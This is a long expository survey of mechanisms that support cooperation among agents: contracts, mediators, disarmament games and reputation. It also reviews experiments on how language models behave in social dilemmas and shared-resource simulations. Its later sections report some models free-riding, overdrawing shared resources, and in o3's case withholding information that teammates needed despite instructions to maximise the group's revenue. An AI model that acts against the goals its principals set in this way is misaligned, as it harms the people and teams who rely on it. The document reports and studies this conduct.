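Both players have to agree to the contract above. A simpler arrangement would let each player make binding promises alone, as employers do when they promise to match their staff's gifts to charity. *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms* (Jackson and Wilkie, 2000; final version 2005) showed that players who can make such promises may still not reach an efficient outcome, even if every promise is enforceable and everyone knows all the payoffs. Many economists, following Ronald Coase, had expected players who can bargain freely to reach one this way.

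Their main example is a Prisoner's Dilemma. With 1 added to every payoff, it matches the common version except that a lone defector gets 5 instead of 4. If each player promises to pay the other 2 for cooperating, a lone defector ends up with 3, the same as for mutual cooperation, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium.

But the row player can do better with a different promise. It offers the column player 1.1 for each player who cooperates, *including itself*. The column player's promise of 2 still stands, so the payoffs are now:

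| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2.8, 3.2 | 0.9, 4.1 |
| **Defect** | 3.9, 1.1 | 1, 1 |

The row player has made cooperation so expensive for itself that it will certainly defect. The column player can see this and still cooperates, because it gets 1.1 by cooperating and only 1 by defecting. The row player gets 3.9 instead of 3. The column player can do the same, and no outcome gives both players as much as each could get this way. The only equilibria are therefore inefficient ones in which the players randomise over what to promise.

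With the common payoffs, the bribe doesn't benefit the player who offers it. It must still be more than 1, so a lone defector who pays it keeps less than the 3 they would get from mutual cooperation. Jackson and Wilkie find that mutual cooperation can be an equilibrium in this version of the game. Tewolde and colleagues write that one-sided payments won't achieve cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but whether that's true depends on the payoffs.

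One-sided promises can also worsen the outcome of a game that already has a good equilibrium. *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) gives a version of Chicken in which the best outcome has the first driver swerving and the second going straight, for payoffs of 1 and 2. If the first driver promises to pay the second 20 if that happens, swerving becomes so costly that the first driver will go straight whatever the second does. The second driver then has to swerve, so the payoffs become 2 and 0, and the first driver gains 1 without ever making the payment.

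Such tricks are harder with three or more players. Suppose player 1 promises to pay each of the other two a large sum *M* if it defects. A single partner could cancel such a promise by offering to pay *M* back, but either of two partners would have to pay back 2*M* after receiving only *M*. Jackson and Wilkie prove that with three or more players, promises can support any outcome that is at least as good for everyone as some equilibrium of the original game. Two players can get the same benefit by adding a third party who has no move in the game and only holds their deposits. The result assumes that players don't team up, because two partners acting together could cancel player 1's promise.

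When the promises work, they may harm outsiders. In another of Jackson and Wilkie's examples, two sellers keep their price at the monopoly level because each has promised to pay its rival half the monopoly profit if it undercuts that rival.

### Requiring consent

*Games with Bilateral Contracts on Side Payments* (Yamada, 2003) shows that a simple right to refuse payments isn't enough to sustain cooperation in the dilemma where a lone defector gets 5. To deter the row player from defecting alone, the column player has to agree in advance to accept a payment that the row player must make if it does so. But the row player can use this payment as a bribe instead of a penalty. It promises to pay 1.5 if it defects alone, refuses all payments from the column player, and defects. The column player then does best by cooperating and taking the 1.5, which leaves the row player with 3.5.

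Cooperation becomes possible if each player can commit to accept the other's payments only when the other has promised exactly what they agreed. For two players, Yamada proves this can support any outcome with the highest total payoff, provided each player gets at least as much as in some non-random equilibrium of the original game. A version with more elaborate conditions works for any number of players. If nobody's agreed payoff is negative, this version doesn't require anyone to promise more than they would have. Such a limit would rule out the driver's promise of 20 in a game worth 2.

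Jackson and Wilkie suggest a contract that rules out all further contracts between the same players. They also suggest splitting the total payoff evenly whatever happens. In the common dilemma, a lone defector then pays the other player 2, so both get 2. Their interests are then identical, and neither can gain from another promise.

Geffner and colleagues start from a similar idea, a vote after the promises in which any player can void them all. This would work, but players can't usually void other people's binding contracts. They therefore propose a procedure that needs no such power:

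1. Each player publicly commits to payments for particular outcomes, up to a small cap. A player can also commit to destroying some of its own payoff.
2. The players vote on whether to continue. If all agree, they go back to step 1.
3. Otherwise, they play the game with all the commitments made so far.

In the dilemma where a lone defector gets 5, suppose players can promise at most 0.25 per round. In each round, both players commit to destroying another 0.25 of their own payoff if they defect alone. After eight rounds, a lone defector would be left with 3, so neither player gains by defecting, and they can stop and cooperate. If either player departs from this plan, the other votes to stop and both defect, for 1 each. The bribe that ruined the earlier scheme had to be larger than 1, which is more than the cap allows in one round.

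The players destroy the penalty instead of paying it to each other because payments would build up until cooperating with a defector was worth more than 1. Mutual defection would then no longer be an equilibrium, and the players would lose the threat that keeps them to the plan.

The main theorem covers games with any number of players. Suppose an equilibrium of the original game survives small changes in the payoffs, and some division of the highest possible total gives every player more than that equilibrium does. Then, for some cap, the procedure has a subgame perfect equilibrium with exactly those payoffs. The players may need payments to reach that division. In one example, the outcome with the highest total gives the first player 10 and the second −3, while the only equilibrium gives both 0. The first player commits to pay the second 1 in each of six rounds, and they end up with 4 and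 3.

The condition about small changes excludes some games, because a player might destroy the original equilibrium with one small promise and force an outcome it prefers. A smaller cap means more rounds. Since the theorem allows many divisions of the gains, players could also disagree about which one to aim for. Geffner and colleagues suggest fixing a default, such as an equal split. Their method also relies on a fallback equilibrium that everyone expects if the plan fails, whereas safe Pareto improvements don't require agreement on how the original game would have gone.

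### Letting a mediator act for both

A *mediator* is a third party with a published plan, to which players may delegate their move. Nobody has to use it. For the Prisoner's Dilemma, the mediator can announce that it will cooperate for both players if both delegate, and defect for a player who delegates alone. With the common payoffs, this gives:

| | Cooperate | Defect | Delegate |
|---|---|---|---|
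| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 | 0, 4 |
| **Defect** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **Delegate** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |

Delegating earns more than cooperating whatever the partner does. It earns the same as defecting if the partner cooperates or defects, and 3 instead of 1 if the partner delegates. Delegating is therefore *weakly dominant*, meaning that it is never worse than any other action and sometimes better. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium, but delegating is the better choice if there is any chance that the partner will delegate. A player therefore doesn't need as much confidence in its partner as a stag hunter does.

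Dov Monderer and Moshe Tennenholtz developed the general theory in a 2009 article, focusing mainly on outcomes that remain stable when players can deviate as a group. In a *strong* equilibrium, no group of players can change their strategies together so that all of them gain. The Prisoner's Dilemma has no strong equilibrium without a mediator, because both players would gain by switching together from mutual defection to mutual cooperation. With the mediator it has one, because no other outcome gives both players more than 3. In a *strong mediated equilibrium*, everyone delegates to the mediator and no group would gain by withdrawing.

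A three-player example shows why the mediator's plan must depend on who delegates. Each player can keep one unit or put it into a pool, which doubles and is split equally among all three. If all contribute, each gets 2. If one player keeps their unit instead of delegating, and the mediator still contributes for the other two, that player gets 2.33 and the others get 1.33 each. To prevent this, the mediator has to announce that it will contribute only if all three delegate. A player who doesn't delegate then gets at most 1, although the two who do also get less than 2.

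In *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev (2023) trained a mediator alongside the agents and rewarded it with the total payoff of the agents that delegated to it. Under this reward alone, some agents stopped delegating, either because the mediator's aims conflicted with theirs or because they could exploit those who still delegated. They fixed this by adding training constraints that made the mediator account for each agent's incentive to delegate. They tested the method in one-shot and sequential versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma and a public goods game. In the sequential games, a mediator was more powerful if agents had to delegate for several steps at a time.

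Monderer and Tennenholtz showed that in symmetric games, where all players are in the same position, a mediator can always achieve the highest total payoff in equilibrium. In other games a mediator may achieve nothing, because it can only choose among the actions the players already have. Tewolde and colleagues give an example in which the first player has a safe action that earns it 1 and a generous action that earns it nothing but can earn its partner 10. No mediator could persuade the first player to choose the generous action, but a contract in which the partner commits to pay 5 for it could, and each player would then end up with 5.

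The mediator must also be able to carry out the players' moves, and the players must trust it to follow its plan. Navigation systems are close to being mediators of this kind, because drivers can let the system choose their route or choose it themselves. Language models can also use mediators and contracts, as experiments in the next section show.

### Giving up options in turns

Having more options usually doesn't hurt a player, but it can when other players respond to those options. In the Traveler's Dilemma described at the start, two agents choose quality levels from 0 to 7 and both end up at 0, earning 2 each. Suppose the first agent verifiably gives up every level except 7. The second agent's best reply is then level 6, which earns the first agent 6 and the second 10. Both earn more than before, but each would prefer that the other give up its options.

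This doesn't work in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where a player who gives up defection altogether gets 0 because the partner defects. In *disarmament games*, which Yuan Deng and Vincent Conitzer introduced in 2017, players take turns giving up options. As Conitzer and Oesterheld explain, countries that reduce their nuclear arsenals have a similar problem. Each wants both sides to have fewer warheads, but neither wants to dismantle most of its own before the other has started.

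The steps can be very small if players can give up *probabilities* of defecting. For example, suppose they take turns halving their maximum probability of defecting. Each still defects as often as its limit allows.

| Latest step | First player's limit | Second player's limit | Average payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 1, 1 |
| First player halves | 50% | 100% | 0.5, 2.5 |
| Second player halves | 50% | 50% | 2, 2 |
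| First player halves | 25% | 50% | 1.75, 2.75 |
| Second player halves | 25% | 25% | 2.5, 2.5 |

Each step lowers the payoff of the player who takes it, but the partner's next step more than makes up for the loss. If either player stops, so does the other. If both continue, their payoffs approach 3. As in a repeated game, if both players knew which step was the last, neither would have a reason to take it, or any step before it.

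Conitzer and Oesterheld report that if players can rule out particular probabilities like this, disarmament can always lead to cooperation. If they can only give up whole actions, disarmament sometimes can't, and working out whether it can is *NP-hard*, meaning that a fast method that worked for every game would also solve a large class of other problems for which nobody knows a fast method. This is hard because a step is safe only if the partner will want to respond in the right way, which depends on all the steps that could follow. Two players with 20 actions each have about a trillion possible combinations of remaining options.

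Each player must be able to verify a step before taking the next one. A person could hardly prove that they will defect at most half the time. Conitzer and Oesterheld think this kind of commitment is more natural for AI agents, whose developers could take turns committing lines of code that rule out certain probabilities.

### What could enforce agreements between AI agents

Jackson and Wilkie mention three ways to make promised payments binding: reputation, courts, and a deposit with a third party. They add that a court might not enforce a promise if the other side gives nothing in return. Courts are also slow and expensive for agents that may make many small deals with strangers.

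A deposit avoids most of these difficulties. In the common dilemma, each agent could hand over 1.5 in advance and lose it to the other if it defects alone, so nobody has to find the defector afterwards or make it pay. But the deposit has to be larger than the gain from defecting, which can be large. The company whose assistant could steal Alice's savings would make $150,000 by defecting and $25,000 by cooperating, so it would have to deposit more than $125,000 to manage an account of $100,000.

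Smart contracts on a blockchain can hold such deposits. If the players' actions are payments, a smart contract can also serve as the mediator. The two charitable funds from the earlier example could each send their last $10,000 to the contract. If both do, it pays everything to the climate charities. If only one does, it pays for street cleaning in that fund's town. Neither fund would have to trust the other or a human intermediary.

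Most agreements concern things that a blockchain can't observe, such as whether an agent did careful work or caught too many fish, so somebody has to report what happened and the players have to trust the report.

Companies have begun to build payment systems for AI agents. In 2025, Coinbase released x402, a standard that lets software pay for online services with digital currency, and Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol, which uses signed records to show that a user authorised an agent's purchase. Such records make it harder for a principal to disown what its agent agreed to. These systems could make the payments a contract requires, but they don't determine whether a partner has defected.

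Disarmament is probably the hardest of the three methods to enforce on software. A dismantled warhead takes time and money to replace, but a company can delete an option from one copy of an agent and run another copy that still has it. An inspector would have to check which copy is running each time the agent acts. The company could instead promise to use only the restricted version and put down a deposit, but enforcement would then depend on a contract again.

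## Four mechanisms tested on the same language models

Repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts can all make cooperation an equilibrium, so theory alone gives a designer little reason to choose one over another. CoopEval, a benchmark by Tewolde and colleagues, compares them by having the same six language models play the same games under each mechanism. It provides the most direct evidence on which of them work for AI agents.

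### The games and the models

The benchmark uses four social dilemmas:

- **Prisoner's Dilemma.** The payoffs are the same as in the similarity experiments: 2 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection and 3 for a lone defector.
- **Traveler's Dilemma.** Two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, each earns that price. Otherwise the cheaper seller earns its own price plus 2, and the other earns the cheaper price minus 2.
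- **Trust Game.** One player decides whether to invest with another, who decides simultaneously whether to share the returns. Each gets 10 if the first invests and the second shares, and 4 if neither does. If the first invests and the second keeps everything, the second gets 20 and the first nothing.
- **Public goods game.** Three players choose whether to contribute to a shared pool, again with the payoffs from the similarity experiments.

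The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, the older GPT-4o, and Qwen3-30B, a small open model. Each had instructions to maximise its own total points. Every combination of models played three times, which produced more than 50,000 decisions.

Under repetition, the same players met again with probability 0.8 after each round and could see the last three rounds. Under reputation, they changed partners at random every round and saw records of past play. For mediation and contracts, each model proposed a design. The players then voted for every proposal they approved of, and the one with the most votes won. A contract took effect only if all the players signed it.

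### Judging a partner by its record

Repetition relies on *direct reciprocity*, in which I help you because you helped me, and reputation relies on *indirect reciprocity*, in which I help you because you helped others. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a game in which a donor can pay a cost *c* to give someone else a larger benefit *b*. Players alternate between giving and receiving, and no pair meets twice. If everyone can see what donors do, players can refuse to help anyone who has ever refused, and this sustains cooperation if the discount factor is at least *c*/*b*. If only the two players involved see the donor's choice, nobody helps in the only subgame perfect equilibrium.

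The simplest way to judge others is *image scoring*, which counts cooperation as good and defection as bad, so punishing a cheat can damage the punisher's own reputation. Suppose Ann defects against Ben because he has cheated several partners. Carl, who sees only Ann's record, may take her for a cheat and defect against her. Ann would then do better to cooperate with Ben, which leaves him unpunished. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) explains that a *second-order* rule avoids this by also considering the reputation of the person on the receiving end. Ann can then defect against Ben without harming her reputation, but Carl has to know Ben's record as well as hers.

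Tewolde and colleagues tested both kinds of information. In their basic reputation system, players see only their partner's recent rounds. The extended system also shows the earlier rounds of the players the partner had met, and of the players those players had met.

### What the theory guarantees

Tewolde and colleagues prove that if every player prefers some outcome of a one-shot game to one of its equilibria, then repetition, extended reputation, mediation and contracts can each support that outcome in a subgame perfect equilibrium. For repetition and reputation, another round must be likely enough. All the proofs use strategies like grim trigger, with the original equilibrium as the punishment. In the benchmark's Prisoner's Dilemma, grim trigger works if the continuation probability is at least 1/2, so 0.8 is more than enough.

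The theorem doesn't say that players will reach the better outcome, since universal defection also remains an equilibrium under all four mechanisms.

The guarantees also differ slightly in strength across the versions that the models played. The proofs for repetition and extended reputation require players to see the whole history. For limited history and basic reputation, the paper proves only that cooperation can be a Nash equilibrium, which may depend on threats that nobody would want to carry out.

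### Large differences in practice

The table shows average payoffs on a scale where 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The scores for single games are the published payoffs rescaled in the same way.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's Dilemma | Trust | Traveler's Dilemma | Public goods | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
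| Extended reputation | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| Basic reputation | 0.41 | 0.67 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.32 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.59 |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.70 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.80 |

The Trust column makes every mechanism look better than it is. Once the first player invests, the two players' total is 20 whether or not the second shares, so the average measures only how often the first player invested.

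Contracts and mediation perform best overall, mainly because of their results in the Traveler's Dilemma and the public goods game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, repetition works nearly as well as either, and it doesn't need anyone to enforce it.

Payoffs can also be unequal even when the average is high. Under contracts, Gemini without reasoning scored 1.14, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, because other players paid it. Claude averaged only 0.56, and Tewolde and colleagues describe it as sometimes overly nice.

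### When users switch to the better models

These averages give all six models equal weight. Tewolde and colleagues also used replicator dynamics to estimate what would happen if users gradually moved to the models that earned more. The calculation starts with equal shares and updates them 1,000 times. Each update multiplies a model's share by *e*^(0.1 × payoff), where the payoff is the model's average against the current mix, and then rescales the shares to add up to 1. If one model consistently earns 0.1 points more than another, its share relative to the other grows about 22,000-fold over the run. The models don't learn anything, since the calculation reuses the results of games they have already played.

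Average payoffs rose to 0.99 under repetition and to 1.00 under mediation and under contracts. Without a mechanism, they fell from 0.07 to 0.02. The calculation can't be done for the reputation games because it needs a payoff for each match-up of models, and partners in those games keep changing.

Most of the rise comes from weak models losing their share of the population. Under mediation, GPT-4o scored 0.24 and Qwen 0.58, while the other four scored between 0.76 and 0.87. GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate even when a good mediator was available. GPT-4o sometimes worked out that delegating was its best action but randomised anyway to "stay unpredictable". With these two models nearly gone, mediation does as well as contracts. GPT-5.2 was also weak in one case, the repeated public goods game, where it did much worse than Claude and Gemini against the final population.

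The final scores therefore apply to a market that can drop the models that cooperate badly. An agent that cannot choose its partners should expect scores closer to the original averages.

### Why equally sound mechanisms performed so differently

With a contract or a mediator, one player's good proposal can be enough for the whole group. At least one proposal won every player's approval between 70% and 90% of the time, except for mediation in the public goods game and contracts in the Trust Game. Players then signed the winning contract at even higher rates.

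The proposals were mostly sound. In the public goods game, 94% of the proposed contracts made cooperation at least weakly dominant, so a player who signed one didn't need to trust anyone. Contracts were harder to design for the Trust Game, whose two players have different roles. Claude's proposals succeeded 83% of the time in that game, and the other models' succeeded between 50% and 67% of the time. A mediator proposal passed if delegating to the mediator would be an equilibrium, which was true of 80% to 89% of proposals for the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Trust Game, but noticeably fewer for the other two games.

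Repetition is harder for players because each has to choose a strategy alone and take a risk in the first round. GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen often defected in that round in the Traveler's Dilemma and the public goods game, the two games where repetition scored worst. The public goods game is also difficult because a player who punishes one defector by no longer contributing hurts the third player too.

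The first round went even worse under reputation, with every model except Gemini defecting 50% to 100% of the time in the same two games. Those defections went on the players' records, where new partners could see them. Models defected 80% to 100% of the time against a partner that had defected in its last round.

Models gained little from cooperating. They cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record yet. Timing may explain part of this difference, since partners lack a record only in the first round and cooperation may have declined afterwards. But the models' stated reasons also suggest that cooperation brought little reward. GPT-5.2 sorted the written reasoning into 15 categories and found doubts about the other players' intentions in 58% of decisions under reputation, the highest rate for any mechanism. Models occasionally gave reciprocity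 as a reason under repetition, but never under reputation.

It is less clear that the extra information in the extended system did harm. Most of its disadvantage comes from the Trust Game, and when Tewolde and colleagues shortened the visible history to two rounds in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the extended system did slightly better than the basic one. In the same tests, basic reputation scored 0.54 when the chance of another round was 70% and 0.32 when it was 90%. This is surprising because a longer future should make a good reputation more valuable, and it suggests that the models may not have weighed those future benefits correctly.

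### How far the ranking generalises

The mechanisms rank differently when nobody is tempted to exploit a partner. Tewolde and colleagues also tested Stag Hunt, in which players who hunt stag together get 5 points each. Players averaged 4.96 points under basic reputation, 4.79 under repetition and 4.33 under contracts, compared with 3.67 without a mechanism. GPT-4o and Qwen did especially badly with contracts, perhaps because they complicated a simple problem.

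With three runs per combination, the result of any single match-up may be due to chance. The averages are more reliable, but they cover only four small games with a few actions, and scores vary widely between games.

Enforcement was also free and perfect. The software made every payment and carried out every mediator's plan, and nobody could dispute what a player had done. If a contract needs a court or a large deposit, it could easily lose its advantage over repetition.

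The newest models in the test date from late 2025. Stronger models would probably sign and delegate more reliably, since the weakest ones caused many of the failures. The instruction to maximise one's own points also limits the results, because an assistant with ordinary instructions might be kinder. But that instruction suits the purpose of the test, since a designer can't count on every principal to ask for kindness.

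### Longer memories and better reputations

Real agents may remember far more than three rounds. *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open models on four repeated games of up to 500 rounds, with a 99% chance of continuing after each round. In 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, cooperation fell as the models saw more history. GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92% of the time in the Prisoner's Dilemma when it saw two rounds and 21% when it saw 80. But five of the seven models kept cooperating almost perfectly in that game, so the problem depends heavily on the model.

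Liu and colleagues separated the effect of the history's length from that of its content by showing models 80 rounds of a trust game, with the oldest 78 replaced by invented mutual cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially, so length alone did not cause the decline. This doesn't prove that the models were making a mistake, because a player using grim trigger would also cooperate if someone erased the defections from the record. Better evidence of a mistake is that removing the written reasoning often reduced the decline. In the game where reasoning lowered its cooperation most, Llama 3.3 70B cooperated 7% of the time with reasoning and 100% without.

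These results suggest that CoopEval's three-round window favoured repetition, because models that cooperated less with long histories usually cooperated most with histories of five rounds or fewer.

Reputation may also work better than CoopEval suggests if agents receive a judgement instead of a raw log. Zhu and colleagues tested their donation game on eight models. After each round, the recipient sent everyone a message about the donor in one of five tones, from praise to harsh criticism. The four reasoning models never helped without this gossip, but helped between 69% and 100% of the time with it. Cooperation dropped sharply when a 0 or 1 with no agreed meaning replaced the messages.

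Other differences could explain some of this success. Future payoffs counted for much more, with a discount factor of 0.99, and a donation game is simpler than most of the dilemmas in CoopEval. Reputation may also generally work less well in groups. According to *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (2026), researchers don't yet know which rules other than image scoring can promote cooperation when more than two players interact at once.

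Labelling a partner as cooperative or competitive can influence how often models cooperate, even when they have better evidence from the partner's behaviour. de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, had models play 20-round Prisoner's Dilemmas against scripted partners. Before each game, they told the model that a questionnaire had shown its partner to be cooperative or competitive, or that nothing was known. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 cooperated 62% of the time with partners labelled cooperative and 42% with those labelled competitive. The partner's behaviour had a much larger effect, with the models cooperating 91% of the time when the partner played a generous strategy and 18% when it played an extortionate one.

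*Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that people also cooperated less when partners changed, 29% of the time compared with 56% with a fixed partner. Most of the small models in the same comparison stayed highly cooperative in both conditions, unlike the models in CoopEval.

### Whether more capable models cooperate less

In 2025, several experiments suggested that reasoning makes models more selfish. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compared models with and without reasoning in 100 one-shot Prisoner's Dilemmas each.

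| Models compared | Cooperation without reasoning | Cooperation with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | 95% | 16% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and its Thinking version | 96% | 3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 3% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without and with extended thinking | 100% | 96% |

In a repeated public goods game, groups of four o1 agents earned less than a fifth as much as groups of four GPT-4o agents. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than its GPT-4o partners by free-riding, and GPT-4o gradually contributed less.

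Tewolde and colleagues found that this gap had closed by late 2025, because newer models without reasoning also defect. Only GPT-4o still cooperated about half the time in most of the unmodified games. The researchers speculate that companies now train all their models on text produced by reasoning models.

A model that has to maximise its own points in a one-shot dilemma should defect, so part of the trend may simply be growing competence. Zhu and colleagues' results support this view. The reasoning models they tested refused to help when helping couldn't benefit them and mostly helped when it could, while some of the ordinary chat models helped in both cases. de Melo and colleagues found no general fall in cooperation between older and newer models. In a game where cooperating is always best, the older models cooperated only about 60% of the time and the newer ones always did. The newer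 models differed most in the last round against a generous partner, when Claude always cooperated and GPT-5.2 always defected.

But selfish instructions can't explain all of the evidence. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave their models no goal in a repeated public goods game whose players could pay to punish or reward one another. On average, 69% of o1-mini agents and 51% of o1-preview agents contributed a quarter of their tokens or less, while none of the agents running on four ordinary models did. For o3-mini, the share was 7%, 0% and 30% at low, medium and high reasoning effort.

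Some models withhold help even when they would lose nothing by giving it and their instructions call for it. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tested groups of ten copies of the same model, which needed information from one another to complete tasks. Sending information carried no penalty, and the prompt told every agent to maximise the group's revenue, so this wasn't a social dilemma. OpenAI's o3 reached 17% of the best possible result, the weaker o3-mini 50% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 79%. Across eight models, general capability didn't predict the result.

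Yadav and colleagues then automated one side of the exchange at a time. When software answered every request, o3 reached 95% of the optimum, so it could do the tasks. When software made the requests and o3 had to answer them, it reached only 15%. Models that withheld information in this way shared more once they received a small bonus for each piece they sent.

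## Rules for a shared resource, among AI agents and among people

Most of the games in the previous section started afresh in every round. When agents draw on a shared stock, such as a fishery or a server with limited capacity, what they take today reduces what they can take tomorrow. AI systems already overuse shared resources. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) mentions crawlers that knocked some small code-hosting sites offline while competing to download training data for language models.

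Economists call such a stock a *common-pool resource*, or a commons. It is hard to keep anyone from using it, and whatever one user takes is no longer there for the others.

### A lake with five fishers

Suppose five fishers share a lake that can hold 100 tons of fish. Each month they catch as much as they like, and the remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons. Starting from a full lake, they can catch a total of 50 tons a month indefinitely, which is 10 tons each.

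If one fisher takes 20 tons while the others take 10 each, the 40 tons left in the lake grow to only 80. For the lake to fill again, the five can catch only 30 tons the next month, or 6 each. The greedy fisher has gained 10 tons and lost 4, while each of the others has lost 4. Every extra ton reduces the group's catch the next month by two tons, but the fisher who takes it bears only a fifth of that loss, or a twentieth in a group of twenty.

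If all five take 20 tons in the first month, the lake is empty. Each then has 20 tons, compared with 120 from a year of restraint. No fisher can prevent this alone. If the other four take 20 tons each, the fifth could leave the last 20 in the water to grow to 40, but an equal share of that would be only 8 tons.

As in the public goods game described earlier, retaliation would also hurt those who kept to the limit, so the group needs a punishment that harms only the offender.

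### Talk and fines among people

Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, tested whether people sharing a resource need an outside authority to enforce their agreements, as Thomas Hobbes implied when he wrote that covenants without the sword are only words. Fishers, irrigators and herders have repeatedly organised themselves, watched one another and punished those who broke their commitments, which the 1991 working-paper version gives as a reason to doubt Hobbes's view.

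In laboratory experiments, groups of eight people repeatedly decided how much to invest in a shared resource whose returns fell as total investment rose. Some groups could talk, either once or repeatedly. In some groups, members could pay a fee to fine another member. The table shows how much of the maximum yield the groups achieved.

| Arrangement | Before fees and fines | After fees and fines |
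|---|---|---|
| No talk, no fines | 21% | 21% |
| Fines only | 37% | 9% |
| One discussion, no fines | 55% | 55% |
| Repeated discussion, no fines | 73% | 73% |
| One discussion, and the group chose to have fines | 93% | 90% |

When people could fine each other but not talk, they ended up worse off than with no fines, because the cost of punishing outweighed the gains from extra restraint. Groups that had agreed on a plan rarely needed to fine anyone. The last row may somewhat overstate the benefit of fines, since these groups chose to have them and may have been more cooperative to begin with. Even so, agreements and fines together worked much better than either did alone, and no outsider had to enforce anything.

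### Language models at the same lake

The five-fisher lake comes from GovSim, a simulation that Piatti, Jin and colleagues built for language models in *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024). Five copies of a model decide privately how much to catch, see what everyone caught, and then discuss it. A run lasts at most 12 months and ends early if fewer than 5 tons of fish remain. Two other scenarios, a shared pasture and a polluted river, use the same arithmetic.

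Eight of the 13 models in the main results never kept a resource going for the full 12 months. GPT-4o succeeded most often, in 53% of runs, followed by Claude 3 Opus at 47% and GPT-4 Turbo at 40%. Many of the weaker models exhausted the resource in the first month.

Piatti and colleagues then removed the discussion for the four models that had survived more than 10% of the time. Without discussion, these models overused the resource by 22% more. In most conversations, the agents had agreed on a catch at or below the sustainable limit. Nothing enforced these agreements, but catches were public, so everyone could see who had broken them.

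The models also had trouble working out the sustainable limit. When Piatti and colleagues asked them to choose a catch on their own, no model chose a sustainable one more than 30% of the time. Telling each agent that the stock would shrink if everyone took more than a stated amount lengthened survival by four months on average. Piatti and colleagues describe this as "what if everybody did that?" moral reasoning. But the message also gave the models the limit they had trouble calculating, so part of the gain may not come from moral reasoning.

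Newer models can preserve a shared resource without talking if it is plentiful. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) had four copies of one model (GPT-5.4 mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite or Grok 4.3) draw electricity from a shared reserve that partly refilled each day. Each agent had instructions to keep its own power supply going. All three models preserved the reserve when the four agents' total demand was no higher than its maximum refill rate. When demand was 10% or 20% above that rate, the agents overdrew the reserve and later suffered shortages.

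Selfishness doesn't fully explain this. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that purely self-interested users would have sustained the reserve if they valued service in the next round at 95% of service now. The models behaved more like users who cared much less about the future, so a rule could have helped them even by their own selfish standard.

### Choosing a group that can punish

Piedrahita and colleagues let each of seven agents choose between two groups with different rules every round for 15 rounds. In both groups, members could contribute up to 20 tokens to a pool, which grew by 60% before the members shared it equally. In one group, they could also spend a token to give another member one token or to take three away.

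The experiment follows one that Gürerk and colleagues ran with people in 2006. By the end, 93% had joined the group with sanctions, although many had avoided it at first. Three of the four ordinary language models joined it at least 97% of the time. The fourth, GPT-4o mini, joined 59% of the time, and the reasoning model o1-mini 28%. One explanation from o1-mini was that without sanctions, contributing nothing would maximise its own payoff.

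People in the sanctioning group punished more than they rewarded, by a ratio of 1.66 to 1. Piedrahita and colleagues found that every model rewarded more than it punished, and GPT-4o never punished. A reward leaves the group's total unchanged because it only moves a token from one member to another, while a punishment destroys four tokens, including what the punisher spends.

In the one run with o3-mini at high reasoning effort, the agents lost more to punishment than they gained by contributing. They contributed 12.6 tokens on average, which would have earned them about 47.5 tokens each per round without punishment. They earned 37, less than the 40 they would have had if nobody had ever contributed or punished. Like the human groups with fines only, the agents had no chance to talk first.

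Rewards don't show whether a group can resist a determined free-rider. Groups of ordinary models contained almost none, so their leniency went untested.

### Voted norms and elected leaders

A group can also adopt a rule that nobody has to obey. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025) had agents fish from a lake without telling them how their catch affected later payoffs. In each round, the agents proposed short rules in ordinary language and voted for one. They could also see how well some of the others were doing and imitate them, and could give up some of their own payoff to punish another agent.

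Gupta and colleagues used three models to test groups without the vote, without information about others, and without either. Groups with neither lasted 16 rounds on average, out of a possible 50. Groups that could only learn from one another lasted 18, and groups that could only vote lasted 27. Groups with both lasted about 23 rounds, as inferred from the averages. Learning from successful neighbours is risky in a fishery because the neighbour who does best this month may be the one depleting the fish.

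The vote didn't help every model. With voting alone, GPT-4o groups lasted 17 rounds, while the other two models averaged 32. Gupta and colleagues also tested stopping punishment halfway through, but only with simple rule-based agents, whose cooperation then collapsed faster.

*Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) tested another variant of GovSim, in which agents elected a leader. Four of the eight agents had different personalities, from altruistic to competitive. At the start of each of six rounds, these four proposed policies and the other four voted. The winner saw everyone's true catch, reported on it and opened the discussion, but each agent still chose its own catch.

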